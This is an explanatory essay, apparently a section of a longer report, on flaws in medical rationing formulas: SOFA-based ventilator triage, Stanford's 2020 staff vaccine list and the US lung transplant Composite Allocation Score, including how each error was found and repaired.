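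Doctors still had to ration care when they had no protocol. ASPR TRACIE's *Template Hospital CSC Resource Allocation Annex* describes uncertainty about whether decisions on scarce dialysis should go through the triage process, and reports that many providers had to allocate treatment without clinical or institutional support. Such decisions leave no scores that researchers can audit, so nobody knows whether they were fairer than decisions based on SOFA would have been.

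Simulations are a good way to find a bad score before it harms anyone. The patients in these records were treated without formal rationing, so researchers could check whether the rule would have picked the people who survived with intensive care. The researchers also had an easier task than the designers of the UK liver score, who had to predict survival both with and without a transplant. Someone who needs a ventilator will usually die without one, so the chance of surviving with it is a fair measure of the benefit.

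Simulations can't show how doctors would behave once the score affected patients' priority. The simulations of the US heart tiers failed because they assumed that treatment would stay the same. SOFA creates the opposite temptation, to treat less, because drugs that support blood pressure add points. A doctor who wanted to protect a patient's priority could delay those drugs or use a lower dose.

Results also depend on which part of the protocol researchers simulate. Most studies tested only the first decision, but *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* simulated the city's spring 2020 surge and included reassessment. After 48 hours, the rule reallocated the ventilators of 72.8% of patients. It didn't appear to worsen disparities by age, race or ethnicity, but that finding is less certain because most of the patients were white or non-Hispanic. The simulation can't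 show whether doctors and families would have accepted so many withdrawals.

### The proposed repairs

Dropping creatinine would help the man with kidney disease, and it reduced the racial miscalibration in Ashana's data. But new kidney failure is a dangerous sign, and the score would miss it without creatinine. It would be better to score the change from a patient's usual level, but this requires an earlier test result, and people who have had little medical care are the least likely to have one. Missing laboratory records caused the same problem when US hospitals tried to restore Black kidney patients' lost waiting time.

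The University of Pittsburgh's April 2021 policy replaced SOFA. It recommends an objective predictor such as LAPS2, a score based on laboratory results and vital signs. Ashana's team had found LAPS2 more accurate and better calibrated for Black patients. Patients get one to four points according to their risk of dying in hospital, and four more if they are likely to die within a year anyway.

The policy then subtracts a point for people from the most deprived neighbourhoods. It identifies these neighbourhoods with the Area Deprivation Index, which combines 17 measures of poverty, education, employment and housing for areas of about 1,500 people. A hospital can look up a patient's address in less than a minute. Using the address also avoids the legal and political obstacles to considering race directly.

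One point is a large adjustment, because each step on the risk scale covers about 25 percentage points. A patient from a deprived area with a 40% risk of dying would rank equally with a patient from elsewhere with a 10% risk. Calibration errors alone would hardly justify that, especially with a better-calibrated score. The stronger reason for the adjustment is that poverty and discrimination made some patients sicker before they arrived, and a hospital that accepts this reason should also accept that it may save fewer lives. Address is also a rough proxy for disadvantage, so some rich patients get the point and some poor patients don't.

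A reserve system would keep a share of ventilators for people from disadvantaged areas and apply the triage rule separately within each group. Miller and colleagues mention this as a way to reflect a community's greater need for intensive care, which changing individual scores would not address. Planners would still have to decide how many ventilators to reserve and who should qualify.

Lotteries don't use predictions, so they can't be miscalibrated by race. How many more people die under a lottery depends on how well the alternative predicts survival. Suppose 20 patients need ten ventilators and will die without one. Ten of them have a 5% risk of dying on a ventilator and the other ten have a 50% risk, roughly the death rates in New York's top and bottom bands before the pandemic. On average, a perfect ranking would save 9.5 people and a lottery would save 7.25. But a score that didn't separate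 the two groups would also save only 7.25, and some of the pandemic results were close to that. The case for a lottery is therefore much stronger among COVID-19 patients with similar scores than among a mixture of stable and dying patients.

*Simulating crisis triage* (2026) includes a lottery that reassigns all the ventilators at random each day. If there were enough for 80% of patients, someone who needed a ventilator for ten days would have only an 11% chance of winning every draw. Letting winners keep their ventilators would prevent this, but it would bring back some of the advantage of falling ill early. Crisis standards reject a simple queue partly because of that advantage. In the New York simulation, a queue could have favoured white and non-Hispanic patients, who had needed ventilators earlier in the surge than Hispanic patients.

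Broad bands are a compromise between scoring and a lottery. The University of Pittsburgh considers both bands and ungrouped scores reasonable. Ungrouped scores use all the information and need no arbitrary cutoffs, whereas bands prevent a tiny difference on a little-tested scale from determining who lives. Jezmir and colleagues found that grouping SOFA scores made little difference to accuracy but produced many more ties. If ties go to a lottery, a hospital with very broad bands allocates ventilators mostly by lottery, even if unintentionally. Bands also make patients near a cutoff more vulnerable to small errors, so two points for old kidney damage could lose a man his ventilator in one state and make no difference in another.

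### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

An international group published an updated score, SOFA-2, in October 2025. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment* describes data from more than three million patients in 1,319 intensive care units across nine countries. The original score's designers had relied on expert consensus and small groups of patients.

*Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025) explains that the update includes instructions for separating long-standing organ damage from new deterioration. That addresses the problem of the man with kidney disease, if the triage team knows his history. The kidney score also covers patients who need dialysis but can't get it. Without that rule, patients could score as healthier than they were because their hospital had run out of dialysis machines.

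SOFA-2 predicts death only slightly better than the original SOFA, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.77, according to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* (2026). Those figures come from general intensive care, where the original also did well, and don't show whether clinicians could use SOFA-2 to choose among patients who all need a ventilator for the same disease. Like the designers of the original, Lobo and colleagues present SOFA-2 as a description of organ failure. They call for further testing in ordinary practice.

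States have also continued to revise their plans. Under Oregon's interim rules of January 2022, hospitals were to consider only short-term survival and keep every patient eligible, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oregon issues hospital crisis care standards amid COVID-19 surge*. In a later consultation, summarised in the Oregon Health Authority's *Public Input Summary Oregon Crisis Care Guidance*, several people asked for triage teams to include someone with expertise in disability, ideally from personal experience. In June 2026 the Minnesota Department of Health issued a new overview of the state's framework, *Crisis and Contingency Standards of Care*, which still defines crisis standards as a substantial change in care that a state government formally declares.

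## Stanford's first COVID-19 vaccine list

Hospitals rarely used their ventilator rules, but in December 2020 they had to ration the first COVID-19 vaccines among their own staff. Stanford Medicine, which runs Stanford University's hospitals in California, ranked its employees with a hand-written point formula. Only seven of its more than 1,300 residents were in line for the first 5,000 doses, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020). Residents are doctors in specialist training, and many were treating COVID-19 patients. The count of residents usually includes fellows, who are further along in their training.

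### What the formula scored

Stanford gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48 and prioritised those with higher scores, according to a slide it confirmed as genuine. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reports that the score depended on age, the prevalence of COVID-19 and guidelines from the state health department. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, said the score was meant to favour higher-risk workers over 65 or under 25.

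BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) cites a copy of the formula that *MIT Technology Review* obtained and describes three job-based measures: the prevalence of COVID-19 in the employee's job role and department, the percentage of positive tests there, and the job role's share of all the COVID-19 tests Stanford had collected.

None of these measured contact with COVID-19 patients. A job's share of the tests also depended on how many people did it. If 2,000 nurses account for 4,000 tests and 50 respiratory therapists account for 200, the therapists have twice as many tests per person, but the nurses' share of the total is 20 times as large.

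Most residents got no age points, which went to staff under 25 or over 65. US doctors are usually at least 26 when they finish medical school, so few residents were under 25, and almost no residents were over 65. It isn't clear why the youngest staff got points. Leonard said the formula also favoured people at high risk of infection outside the hospital, and youth may have been a proxy for that risk.

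### Two doctors and one blank field

The weights in this example are invented, because BigDATAwire found it unclear how the parts of the score fitted together and Stanford declined to discuss them. Age is worth up to 1 point, job and department up to 1.48, and state guidance up to 1. One doctor is 68 and has seen patients only by video since March. The other is a 29-year-old resident on a COVID-19 ward.

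| | Senior doctor at home | Resident on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.0 | 0 |
| Job and department | 0.6 | 0 |
| State guidance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The senior doctor gets 0.6 points for her department, although she hasn't entered it in nine months. The resident gets no points for department because he rotates between units and has no assigned location.

If the COVID-19 ward is worth 1.4 points, filling in the blank raises his total to 2.4, which is still below hers. He moves ahead only if the hospital also records that she works from home, which cuts her score to 2.0. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, describe a similar 68-year-old whose normal job suggests a high risk, but who no longer faces it because they work from home.

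### How good the evidence is for each cause

The effect of age is well documented. In a statement to her department, Leonard wrote that the formula had placed most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses. She added that Stanford's leaders had not realised almost none would be in the first wave "given the impact of age on the allocation." If those residents and fellows had been spread evenly over the 10,000 places, at least 325 would have been in the first 5,000.

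The evidence about missing locations is weaker. Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) cites a leaked email in which a chief resident, relaying what Stanford's leaders had said, wrote that residents got zero points because they had no location, such as a particular nursing unit. A Stanford spokesperson declined to confirm the details. The explanation is plausible, since two of the job measures used the employee's department, but the published descriptions of the slide don't include how the formula treated a blank.

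Location probably wasn't the only problem. Los Angeles Times' *Stanford ‘neglecting its front-line workers’ in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say* (2020) reports an anonymous resident's claim that some fully qualified intensive care doctors were also missing from the list. Those doctors presumably had an assigned unit, so if the account is right, age or the choice of job measures kept them off.

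### Missing data treated as low risk

In a formula that adds up points, counting a blank as zero has the same effect as finding no risk. At Stanford, the people without a location were those who moved between wards, so a blank was a sign that they might be exposed to infection in several places. Blanks scattered at random among the staff would have done limited harm.

When a person's location was missing, the designers could have stopped the calculation and asked the department where the person was working. They could also have used an average over each resident's rotations, although that would understate the risk to a resident on a COVID-19 ward that week. A current rota would have been better than a permanent department or an average.

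A filler value can also be too high. *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference* (Lünich and Kieslich, 2022) describes software that the German state of Bavaria used in early 2021 to assign vaccination appointments. The priority group included everyone aged 80 or over and some younger people, such as medical staff. The software put the oldest first, but it replaced the age of anyone under 80 with a random value between 80 and 100. If every whole number was equally likely, 20 of the 21 possible values put the younger person ahead of a real 80-year-old. Few 80-year-olds got appointments, and staff had to contact them individually.

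### From Tuesday's warning to Friday's protest

| Date in December 2020 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 15th | Leaders learned of the error and decided not to revise the list | Chief residents' letter |
| Thursday 17th | Stanford released the list; its chief medical officer apologised to residents | Letter and email obtained by reporters |
| Friday 18th | Vaccinations began; residents protested; Stanford apologised publicly | Press reports and Stanford's statements |
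| Monday 21st | More than 600 residents and fellows had received a dose | Chief medical officer's figures |

The claim about Tuesday matters most, and only the residents made it. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to say whether leaders had known of an error before the release. He said the mistake was that "the initial lists were intended for review" but people took them as final once they were published, and that Stanford began correcting them on Thursday morning. In their apology on Friday, the leaders admitted that they should have acted more swiftly, which fits the residents' account but doesn't prove it.

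The protest took place outside the hospital, where Stanford had invited journalists to photograph the first injections. Some departments had already started correcting the allocation themselves. Mary Hawn, the chair of surgery, asked colleagues on the list to give their places to residents who saw patients, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*.

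Stanford's first change to how it allocated doses was hardly an improvement. Andrea Henkel, a resident who queued for 90 minutes on Friday, described a first-come, first-served "free-for-all" that lasted until the day's doses ran out. A queue favours people who can leave work, which doctors in the middle of an intensive care shift usually can't do.

Within days, Stanford adopted a more orderly plan. It asked department heads to name the people at highest risk and sorted workplaces into three levels of exposure. Emergency departments, intensive care and COVID-19 units came first, then other hospital areas, then outpatient clinics and remote work. Age and existing illnesses counted for less than before. According to Leonard, division chiefs, associate chairs and education leaders decided that faculty members on the original list would wait until all front-line residents and fellows had received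 a dose. Stanford also set up a committee to oversee the plan, and chief residents were to have a voice on hospital committees.

The harm was limited because supply grew quickly. Stanford expected nearly 25,000 doses by the end of the year, so even the original formula might have delayed vaccination for most residents by only a week or two, though they would have spent that time treating patients during a surge.

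### The argument for counting age

Sehgal defended the general approach by noting that any choice of weights puts somebody further back in the queue. Giving more weight to the risk of severe illness favours older staff, while giving more to contact with COVID-19 patients favours younger ones. Jeffrey Bien, a Stanford oncology fellow, told Ross and Brodwin that a formula for preventing deaths would differ from one for preventing infections.

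That defence is stronger than it may seem. Suppose a 68-year-old doctor who catches the virus is 100 times as likely to die of it as a 29-year-old resident who catches it. The resident then has the higher risk of death only if he is more than 100 times as likely to be infected, and the doctor can still catch the virus from her family even if she works from home. If the only aim was to prevent deaths among staff, ranking her first might be correct.

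Hospital staff were at the front of the national queue because they were exposed at work and patients depended on them. A 68-year-old doctor at home had no better claim on those grounds than any other 68-year-old at home. The epidemiologist Whitney Robinson made much the same point on Twitter, criticising Stanford for applying an age rule to people selected for their theoretical exposure.

State guidance also supports the residents. The California Department of Public Health's *Guidelines to Californias Health Departments Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccine During Phase 1A* (2020) based priority on exposure "during work, not outside of work". If a facility didn't have enough vaccine for all its workers, occupational exposure was the primary criterion. Age came second and could only decide between people with similar exposure. Stanford's formula included the guidance as one component but then added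 points for age, so a high age score could outweigh low exposure.

*Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* (Parker, Persad and Peek, 2022) explains that federal guidance defined health care personnel so broadly that the group contained an estimated 21 million people, including laboratory researchers. Hospitals that vaccinated employees with no patient contact were following that guidance. Stanford's list did not violate federal recommendations by including people who worked from home, but it left out people with a much stronger claim to the vaccine.

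### How other hospitals ranked their staff

At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a group of doctors, administrators and ethicists started with exposure to the virus and gave priority to everyone who worked in COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, including the cleaners. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated there were nurses and medical residents, and another 17.5% were emergency and intensive care faculty. UCSF assigned at least some of the first appointments by lottery.

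UCSF also used a fixed rule, so the difference between the hospitals wasn't simply that one used an algorithm. The University of Wisconsin's health system used a scoring tool that included age, but the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *UW researchers develop tool to equitably distribute limited vaccines* explains that the tool applied age and socioeconomic status to people whose jobs carried similar risks. That is close to the order California recommended.

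*Factors Associated With COVID-19 Vaccine Receipt by Health Care Personnel* describes another academic hospital, which ranked staff by the kind and duration of their contact with patients. The hospital offered the vaccine in five rounds and reached everyone within four weeks.

Karen Hao, who co-wrote the *MIT Technology Review* report, found that many hospitals prioritized employees only by department. Such a rule is easier to explain and check than Stanford's, but it doesn't account for a nurse's age and illnesses. It could also miss residents, as Stanford's did, unless somebody found out where they were working.

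### Blaming the algorithm

Tim Morrison, a director at the hospital, told the protesters on Friday, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work." The chief residents' letter also said leaders had pointed to an error in an algorithm. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of Impact Pro, objected that no one should hide behind such an error "when they literally designed the algorithm."

He was right about responsibility. As far as anyone has shown, the software carried out its instructions correctly. People chose the weight on age, decided what to measure about each job and approved the results. If the blank locations scored zero, that also resulted from how people had written the rule, even if nobody intended it. Unlike the age points, the untested change to the UK liver scheme in 2019 was a software error.

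Commentators also disagreed about how complicated the formula was. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) accuses administrators of using its complexity as an excuse, while Hao, interviewed in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021), called it little more than a set of rules turned into numbers. It was simple enough to calculate by hand, so calling it complex made a choice of priorities sound like a technical matter. Residents could not do the calculation themselves because Stanford had not shown them the formula.

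In its official statement on Friday, Stanford took "complete responsibility" for the errors and did not mention an algorithm. Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of bioinformatics, thought well-meaning people had made an honest mistake.

### A check that needed only a job title

The designers could have found the fault by sorting the first 5,000 names by job and counting the residents. Only seven of the 1,300 residents were included, about half of one per cent, which was far too few for a group that was treating COVID-19 patients and that Stanford was asking to volunteer for more intensive care work. This check needed no data on medical outcomes and no statistical model, unlike the tests that revealed the racial bias in Impact Pro.

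A useful check had to count the residents in the first 5,000 places, because only 5,000 doses were available. A check of the first 10,000 would have found most of the residents and might have reassured everyone. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, suggested to Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have sent staff the tool and asked them to enter their job, age and level of training. That would also have reached people the designers had overlooked, such as the intensive care doctors reportedly missing from the list.

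But a check helps only if somebody can act on the result. Residents complained that neither they nor department chairs had taken part in the decisions, and Hao said staff had no way to give feedback once the list was out. If the chief residents were right about Tuesday, Stanford's leaders had two days to correct the list but released it anyway.

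## Explicit weights and a quick correction: the US lung score

Unlike Stanford's vaccine formula, the Composite Allocation Score, which has ranked US lung transplant candidates since 9 March 2023, is public. It adds points for urgency, expected survival, difficulty of finding a matching donor, age under 18, earlier living donation and distance. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score* gives every weight and formula, so anyone can calculate a score. The first version contained a serious error, which the OPTN found after about four months and corrected within seven.

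### From groups to a single sum

The previous system sorted candidates into groups, such as people with the donor's exact blood type at hospitals within 250 nautical miles. Everyone in one group got an offer before anyone in the next, and urgency and expected survival affected only the order within a group. In an example from Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *Why the new system for organ allocation is an improvement*, a patient in little danger 230 nautical miles from the donor could get the lungs ahead of a very sick patient 251 nautical miles away.

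The new score has no groups, so a high rating on one attribute can make up for a low rating on another. The OPTN calls this approach continuous distribution. Each attribute gets a rating from 0% to 100%, which the software multiplies by a weight.

| Attribute | Weight in March 2023 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
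| Survival: expected days alive in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type: share of donors with incompatible blood | 5 | 4.7 |
| Antibodies: share of donors whose tissue the candidate would reject | 5 | 4.7 |
| Height: share of donors of the wrong size | 5 | 4.7 |
| Under 18 when joining the list | 20 | 18.9 |
| Earlier living organ donor | 5 | 4.7 |
| Distance between the hospitals | 10 | 15 |

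The survival rating is a straight line, the expected days alive divided by 1,826. The urgency rating curves upwards. If W is the number of days a patient can expect to live in the next 365 without a transplant, the rating is:

(25^(1 − W/365) − 1)/24

Under the current weights, a patient who can expect 300 days of life gets 0.8 points for urgency, and one who can expect 30 days gets 17.9.

Like the UK liver score, the US lung score ignores survival beyond five years, but the cap matters less for lungs. In a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, two doctors who run Tampa General Hospital's lung programme put median survival after a transplant at about 4.9 years for people with pulmonary fibrosis, a common reason for the operation. They make the opposite complaint to the British one, arguing that older patients with fibrosis lose too many points because their predicted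 survival is shorter.

### Two candidates for one pair of lungs

Suppose the lungs of a donor with type O blood would suit two adults. The woman has type O blood and can expect to live 240 of the next 365 days without a transplant, or 1,300 of the next 1,826 with one. She is too small or too large for 40% of donors, and her hospital is 250 nautical miles away. The man has type A blood, and his expected figures are 200 and 1,350 days. He is the wrong size for 10% of donors, and his hospital is 100 miles away. Neither has troublesome antibodies or has donated an organ. Their current scores are:

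| | Woman, type O | Man, type A |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Survival | 16.8 | 17.5 |
| Blood type | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Height | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Distance | 12.9 | 13.2 |
| Total | 36.7 | 34.2 |

The woman gets the first offer, although the man is in more danger, because he is more likely to get another chance. His blood type lets him accept lungs from 86% of donors, while hers lets her accept them from only 50%.

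An attribute's weight alone doesn't show how much it affects the ranking. Survival supplies about half of each patient's total but separates the two patients by less than a point, while blood type, with a fifth of the weight, separates them by more than four points.

Because the weights are public, anyone can also work out which patients they favour. For example, a 17-year-old and an adult might both have type O blood and be 120 miles from the donor. If the teenager can expect to live 347 of the next 365 days without a transplant and 1,650 days after one, and the adult can expect 10 and 1,300, the teenager scores 58.3 and the adult 56.2. People will disagree about whether that is right, but the OPTN can't claim that it follows from medicine alone. Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution and commented in a personal capacity, objects to the sudden loss of 18.9 points for anyone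 who joins the list just after turning 18, and proposes points that taper off until about age 21.

### How the OPTN set the weights

The OPTN consulted the public on the score's proposed components from August to October 2020, through Alcorn (2020), *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project*. It also ran exercises in which people compared two aims at a time and said which mattered more and by how much. Such answers can be turned into weights. If somebody thinks urgency matters twice as much as access for children, and access for children twice as much as distance, the weights are in the ratio 4:2:1, or about 57%, 29% and 14%.

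Comparisons like these show what people value, but few participants could know how many deaths an extra five points for distance would cause. In 2021, analysts therefore simulated several versions of the score, giving distance 10%, 15% or 20% of the weight and urgency either the same weight as survival or twice as much. The lung committee chose 10% for distance and equal weights for urgency and survival.

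The curves mattered as much as the weights. A participant who thought blood type deserved 5 points out of 100 would probably have been surprised that no candidate could get even half a point for it under the first version.

### Fewer transplants for type O

Type O lungs can go to people with any blood type, but people with type O blood can normally accept only type O lungs. About half of donors and half of candidates have type O blood, so type O candidates get a proportionate share only if nearly all type O lungs go to them. The old system mostly ensured this by putting candidates with the donor's blood type first. The new score dropped that rule so that very sick patients with other blood types could get lungs sooner, and used points to protect type O candidates instead.

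The points were far too few. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, explains that the designers used one curve for blood type, antibodies and height. If x is the share of donors a candidate can't use, the rating was:

(100^x − 1)/99

The curve gives most of the points to candidates who match almost no donors. A candidate who can't use 99% of donors gets 95% of the five points. A type O candidate, who can't use 50% of donors, got 9% of them, or 0.455 points.

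The committee had considered giving blood type more weight. But the 2021 simulation predicted that type O candidates would get transplants at a higher rate under every version of the score, so the committee feared that extra points would be unfair to everyone else. It decided to monitor transplants by blood type after the launch, and in July 2023 it received the first three months of results.

| | Three months before | Three months after |
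|---|---|---|
| Transplants for type O candidates | 308 | 276 |
| Their share of all lung transplants | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| Share of type O lungs that went to type O candidates | 86.3% | 67.5% |

The fall is worse than it looks, because these figures imply that total lung transplants rose from about 670 to 780. If type O candidates had kept their old share, they would have received roughly 80 more transplants. They were no sicker than other candidates when they joined the list, but they were sicker by the time they received transplants.

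The simulation had missed this because it let candidates receive lungs from donors of any blood type. Many of the type O transplants it predicted would have been impossible in practice. The live system screened out incompatible donors correctly, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*. The heart simulations went wrong by assuming that doctors wouldn't change their behaviour, which is hard to predict, whereas the lung simulation left out a rule that every transplant doctor knows. Its builders could have caught the mistake by counting the simulated transplants between incompatible blood types, which should have been close to zero.

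### Four new numbers

The committee kept the weight at five and changed the curve so that type O candidates would get all five points. Type B went from 0.24 points to 2.24, type A from 0.05 to 0.30, and type AB stayed at zero. The man in the example above would have ranked first under the original blood-type ratings, by 34.0 to 32.4.

Committee leaders compared 11 ways of awarding the points and recommended six. They used an older simulation, with the blood-type error corrected, and a re-sorting of real lists from that spring. The full committee favoured the four options based on the mix of donors' blood types, which changes little from year to year. The other two depended on how urgent patients currently were and would have needed frequent revision. The committee also rejected a straight-line version of the scale it adopted, because that version would have raised the median distance between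 hospitals to an estimated 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 for the one it chose.

Public comment ran from 24 August to 7 September 2023, two weeks instead of the usual 45 days or more. The board approved the change on 22 September, according to OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023), and UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023) dates the new points to 27 September. The British revision for liver cancer patients took almost three years, and the heart committee's amendment took effect nearly seven years after the tiers. Unlike those groups, the lung committee was already counting the right thing, had an effect large enough to appear within three months, and could change the points without new data.

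*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the revised points would have shifted about 58 transplants (95% confidence interval 35 to 81) from candidates with other blood types to type O candidates, and prevented about five deaths among type O candidates on the waiting list.

The correction was incomplete. In October 2025 the committee was planning a further increase for type O, after simulations in which giving blood type more weight left total waiting-list deaths and travel stable (OPTN, 2025). Adding separate points for each disadvantage also ignores how disadvantages combine. Suppose two candidates have type O blood, which halves the supply of donors for each. If one candidate's size suits every donor and the other's suits only 20%, the first can accept one donor in two and the second about one in ten, yet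 both get the same 4.7 points for blood type. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University have proposed scoring blood type and height in combination, as MLO's *Proposed scoring system may enhance equity in organ transplantation* (2024) reports.

### Fewer deaths, longer journeys

Early results are good for patients as a whole. A review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), finds more transplants and lower waiting-list mortality under the new score, with no drop in short-term survival after transplant. RT, a magazine for respiratory therapists, reports on a study in which the most urgent 5% of candidates were three times less likely to die waiting than under the system in use before 2017. That comparison somewhat overstates the score's effect, because the OPTN had already widened the area for sharing lungs in 2017.

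OPTN (2021) expected fewer lung recoveries to require flying, but the median distance between the donor's hospital and the recipient's rose from 193 nautical miles to 359 in the first months. Most lungs that go further than about 50 miles travel by air, so flying is unlikely to have declined. Longer flights cost more and take surgical teams away for longer.

The lists also became harder to work through. The number of transplant centres on each list rose by 50% (OPTN, 2025). A member of the lung committee pointed out that centres have an hour to answer the first notification and then half an hour per candidate, so going through the top 20 candidates could take at least 11 hours (OPTN, 2025). By 2024, organ procurement organizations were placing about 15% of lungs out of sequence.

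HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, linked the rise in skipping to the new score. Its best evidence is that compliance fell more in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation most, than in the West. But skipping also increased for organs that have no such score, so the score can't be the whole explanation.

### The emergency change of November 2025

In October 2025 the OPTN's board told the lung committee to propose a remedy. The committee met on 17 November, and all 12 members who voted wanted to leave the weights unchanged and keep monitoring, because skipping had already begun to fall. They worried that more weight on distance would harm children and short people. Asked for a fallback, nine chose a weight of 15% with a steeper distance scale, and three abstained. In simulations, that option cut the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and slightly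 increased waiting-list deaths, though the increase was within the margin of error.

Three days later, the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight to 15% as an emergency action (OPTN, 2025). Because the weights must add up to 100%, every other attribute lost about an eighteenth of its weight.

A type O candidate lost only 0.28 points from this, although many critics object that it diluted the points for type O. The new distance scale matters much more. A candidate now loses nine points between 400 and 1,000 miles, almost as many as distance was worth in total before. If the woman in the example were 700 miles from the donor, her score would drop to 32.0 and the man would get the lungs.

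The patient group Lung Transplant Foundation and the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation say the board lacked evidence for the change and bypassed the usual consultation. Sinha adds that the change did not take effect until May 2026, which suggests there was no emergency. The Tampa doctors note that centres unwilling to travel could already filter out distant offers.

HRSA can reasonably reply on the principle that weights protect nobody if organ procurement organizations ignore the list, and by the agency's count skipping had affected about 90% of waiting patients. But the committee had the stronger case on timing, because skipping had fallen close to its level before the new score by the day of the vote, and a few more months of data would have shown whether the improvement would last. Public comment closed on 3 July 2026. The change expires 12 months after it took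 effect unless the board adopts or replaces it.

### Kidneys, livers and hearts

The OPTN intended to rank candidates for other organs in the same way, and its committees spent years preparing. In July 2025 HRSA paused all new work on continuous distribution (*Modernization in Action*, 2025). The head of its transplant branch gave the reasons in a memo, *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets* (Lynch, 2025). The main reason was that the network had little money, and skipped patients and donor safety were more urgent. Before resuming, the OPTN would have to submit a plan to reduce skipping in lung allocation and another for monitoring score-based allocation of the next organ, possibly the heart.

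In November 2025, board members were still discussing how to lift the pause. The most advanced kidney proposal at that point was a faster procedure for placing organs, with no new score. The OPTN hoped to use it as a model for other organs.

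## How the errors arose, how they were found and how they were repaired

The OPTN's lung committee found and corrected its blood-type error within seven months of launch. Most of the other errors took years to repair, and some have not been repaired. In the table below, detection means the first known warning or measurement, and the last column gives the time from detection until a change took effect. The UK liver score has two rows because it contained two errors.

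| Case | Intended aim | What was scored | Kind of error | Who found it | Launch to detection | Detection to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care-management score | Help the patients who would benefit most | Next year's medical costs | Wrong target | Researchers with full data | Unknown; published 2019 | Fix tested in 2019; release unconfirmed |
| UK liver score, five-year cap | Most extra life from each liver | Life gained within five years | Truncated target | Patient group | Three years before launch | Still unrepaired in early 2026 |
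| UK liver score, cancer | Most extra life from each liver | Survival predicted by a separate cancer model | Missing input | Monitoring committee | 20 months | Three years |
| MELD, women | Most urgent first | Blood tests, with creatinine unadjusted for sex | Biased input | Researchers | Unclear | Partial fix 21 years after launch |
| Kidney listing, race | Equal kidney function, equal start | Creatinine estimate, raised for Black patients | Biased input | Researchers | 12 years, according to a lawsuit | 11 years |
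| Heart tiers | Most urgent first | Current treatment | Gaming | Commenters, then researchers | Two years before launch | Nine years |
| Ranking of OPOs | More transplants | Transplants plus research pancreases | Wrong target; gaming | Senate committee | 16 months | Partial fix after 21 months |
| Ventilator triage | Save the most lives | Organ failure | Wrong target; biased input | Disability groups, then researchers | Before any documented refusal | About a year in one model policy; varies by state |
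| Stanford vaccine list | Protect staff at highest risk | Age, and test counts by job | Wrong target; missing input | Hospital leaders, then residents | Two days before release, according to residents | Under a week |
| Lung score | Balance urgency, survival and access | Blood type, with too few points for type O | Wrong weight | Routine monitoring | Four months | Under three months |

The flaws were often easy to find. The British patient group and the commenters on the heart tiers correctly warned of problems before either formula took effect. The Senate committee wrote to the health department four months before the OPO measures took effect. In the heart, lung and pancreas cases, the designers had considered the problem that later appeared but accepted a forecast that it would be small.

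### Kinds of error

Impact Pro is the clearest case of a wrong target, because it accurately predicted cost, which was not what the hospitals cared about. The five-year cap is a truncated target, which measures the right thing but stops too soon. Stopping early isn't always a mistake. The same cap does less damage in the US lung score, and the University of Pittsburgh's ventilator policy excludes later years on purpose.

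Three of the cases each fit two categories. CMS chose to count pancreases used for research as transplants, which was the wrong target from the start, but the rule would have mattered little if OPOs had not responded to it. Stanford counted tests instead of contact with patients, and it apparently also had no location data for its residents. SOFA's designers meant it to describe organ failure, so it was a doubtful target for triage even before anyone examined its creatinine component.

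The lung error was solely in the weighting. The committee measured the right things with good data, but its curve gave type O candidates less than a tenth of the available points.

The kind of error largely determined how hard the repair was. The lung committee needed only four new numbers. Optum could keep its inputs and retrain its model on a different target. But statisticians can't extend the liver score's time horizon without decades of follow-up or extrapolation. Gaming is the hardest to repair permanently, because the people who control the inputs can adapt again, for instance by switching to a heart pump that the new rule doesn't cover.

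### Who was in a position to notice

Obermeyer and colleagues could show both the bias in Impact Pro and its cause because they had the score's inputs and outputs, as well as data on the patients' later health. They point out that without the training data and the quantity a model predicts, outsiders can document a disparity but can only guess at its cause.

Sarah Meredith, the British liver patient, needed only a web calculator to see how her age affected her score. A calculator can't show whether the predictions come true, though, or how many people are affected. Official explanations helped her less than the calculator did. Narayanan and colleagues complain that public information about the score focused on its inputs, when the choice of what to predict often matters more for fairness.

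Routine monitoring detects only the problems that its chosen measures cover. It was quickest for lungs because the committee had decided before launch to count transplants by blood type. The British committee found the cancer problem by looking at offers to cancer patients, but missed the age effect because it judged the scheme by deaths on the waiting list.

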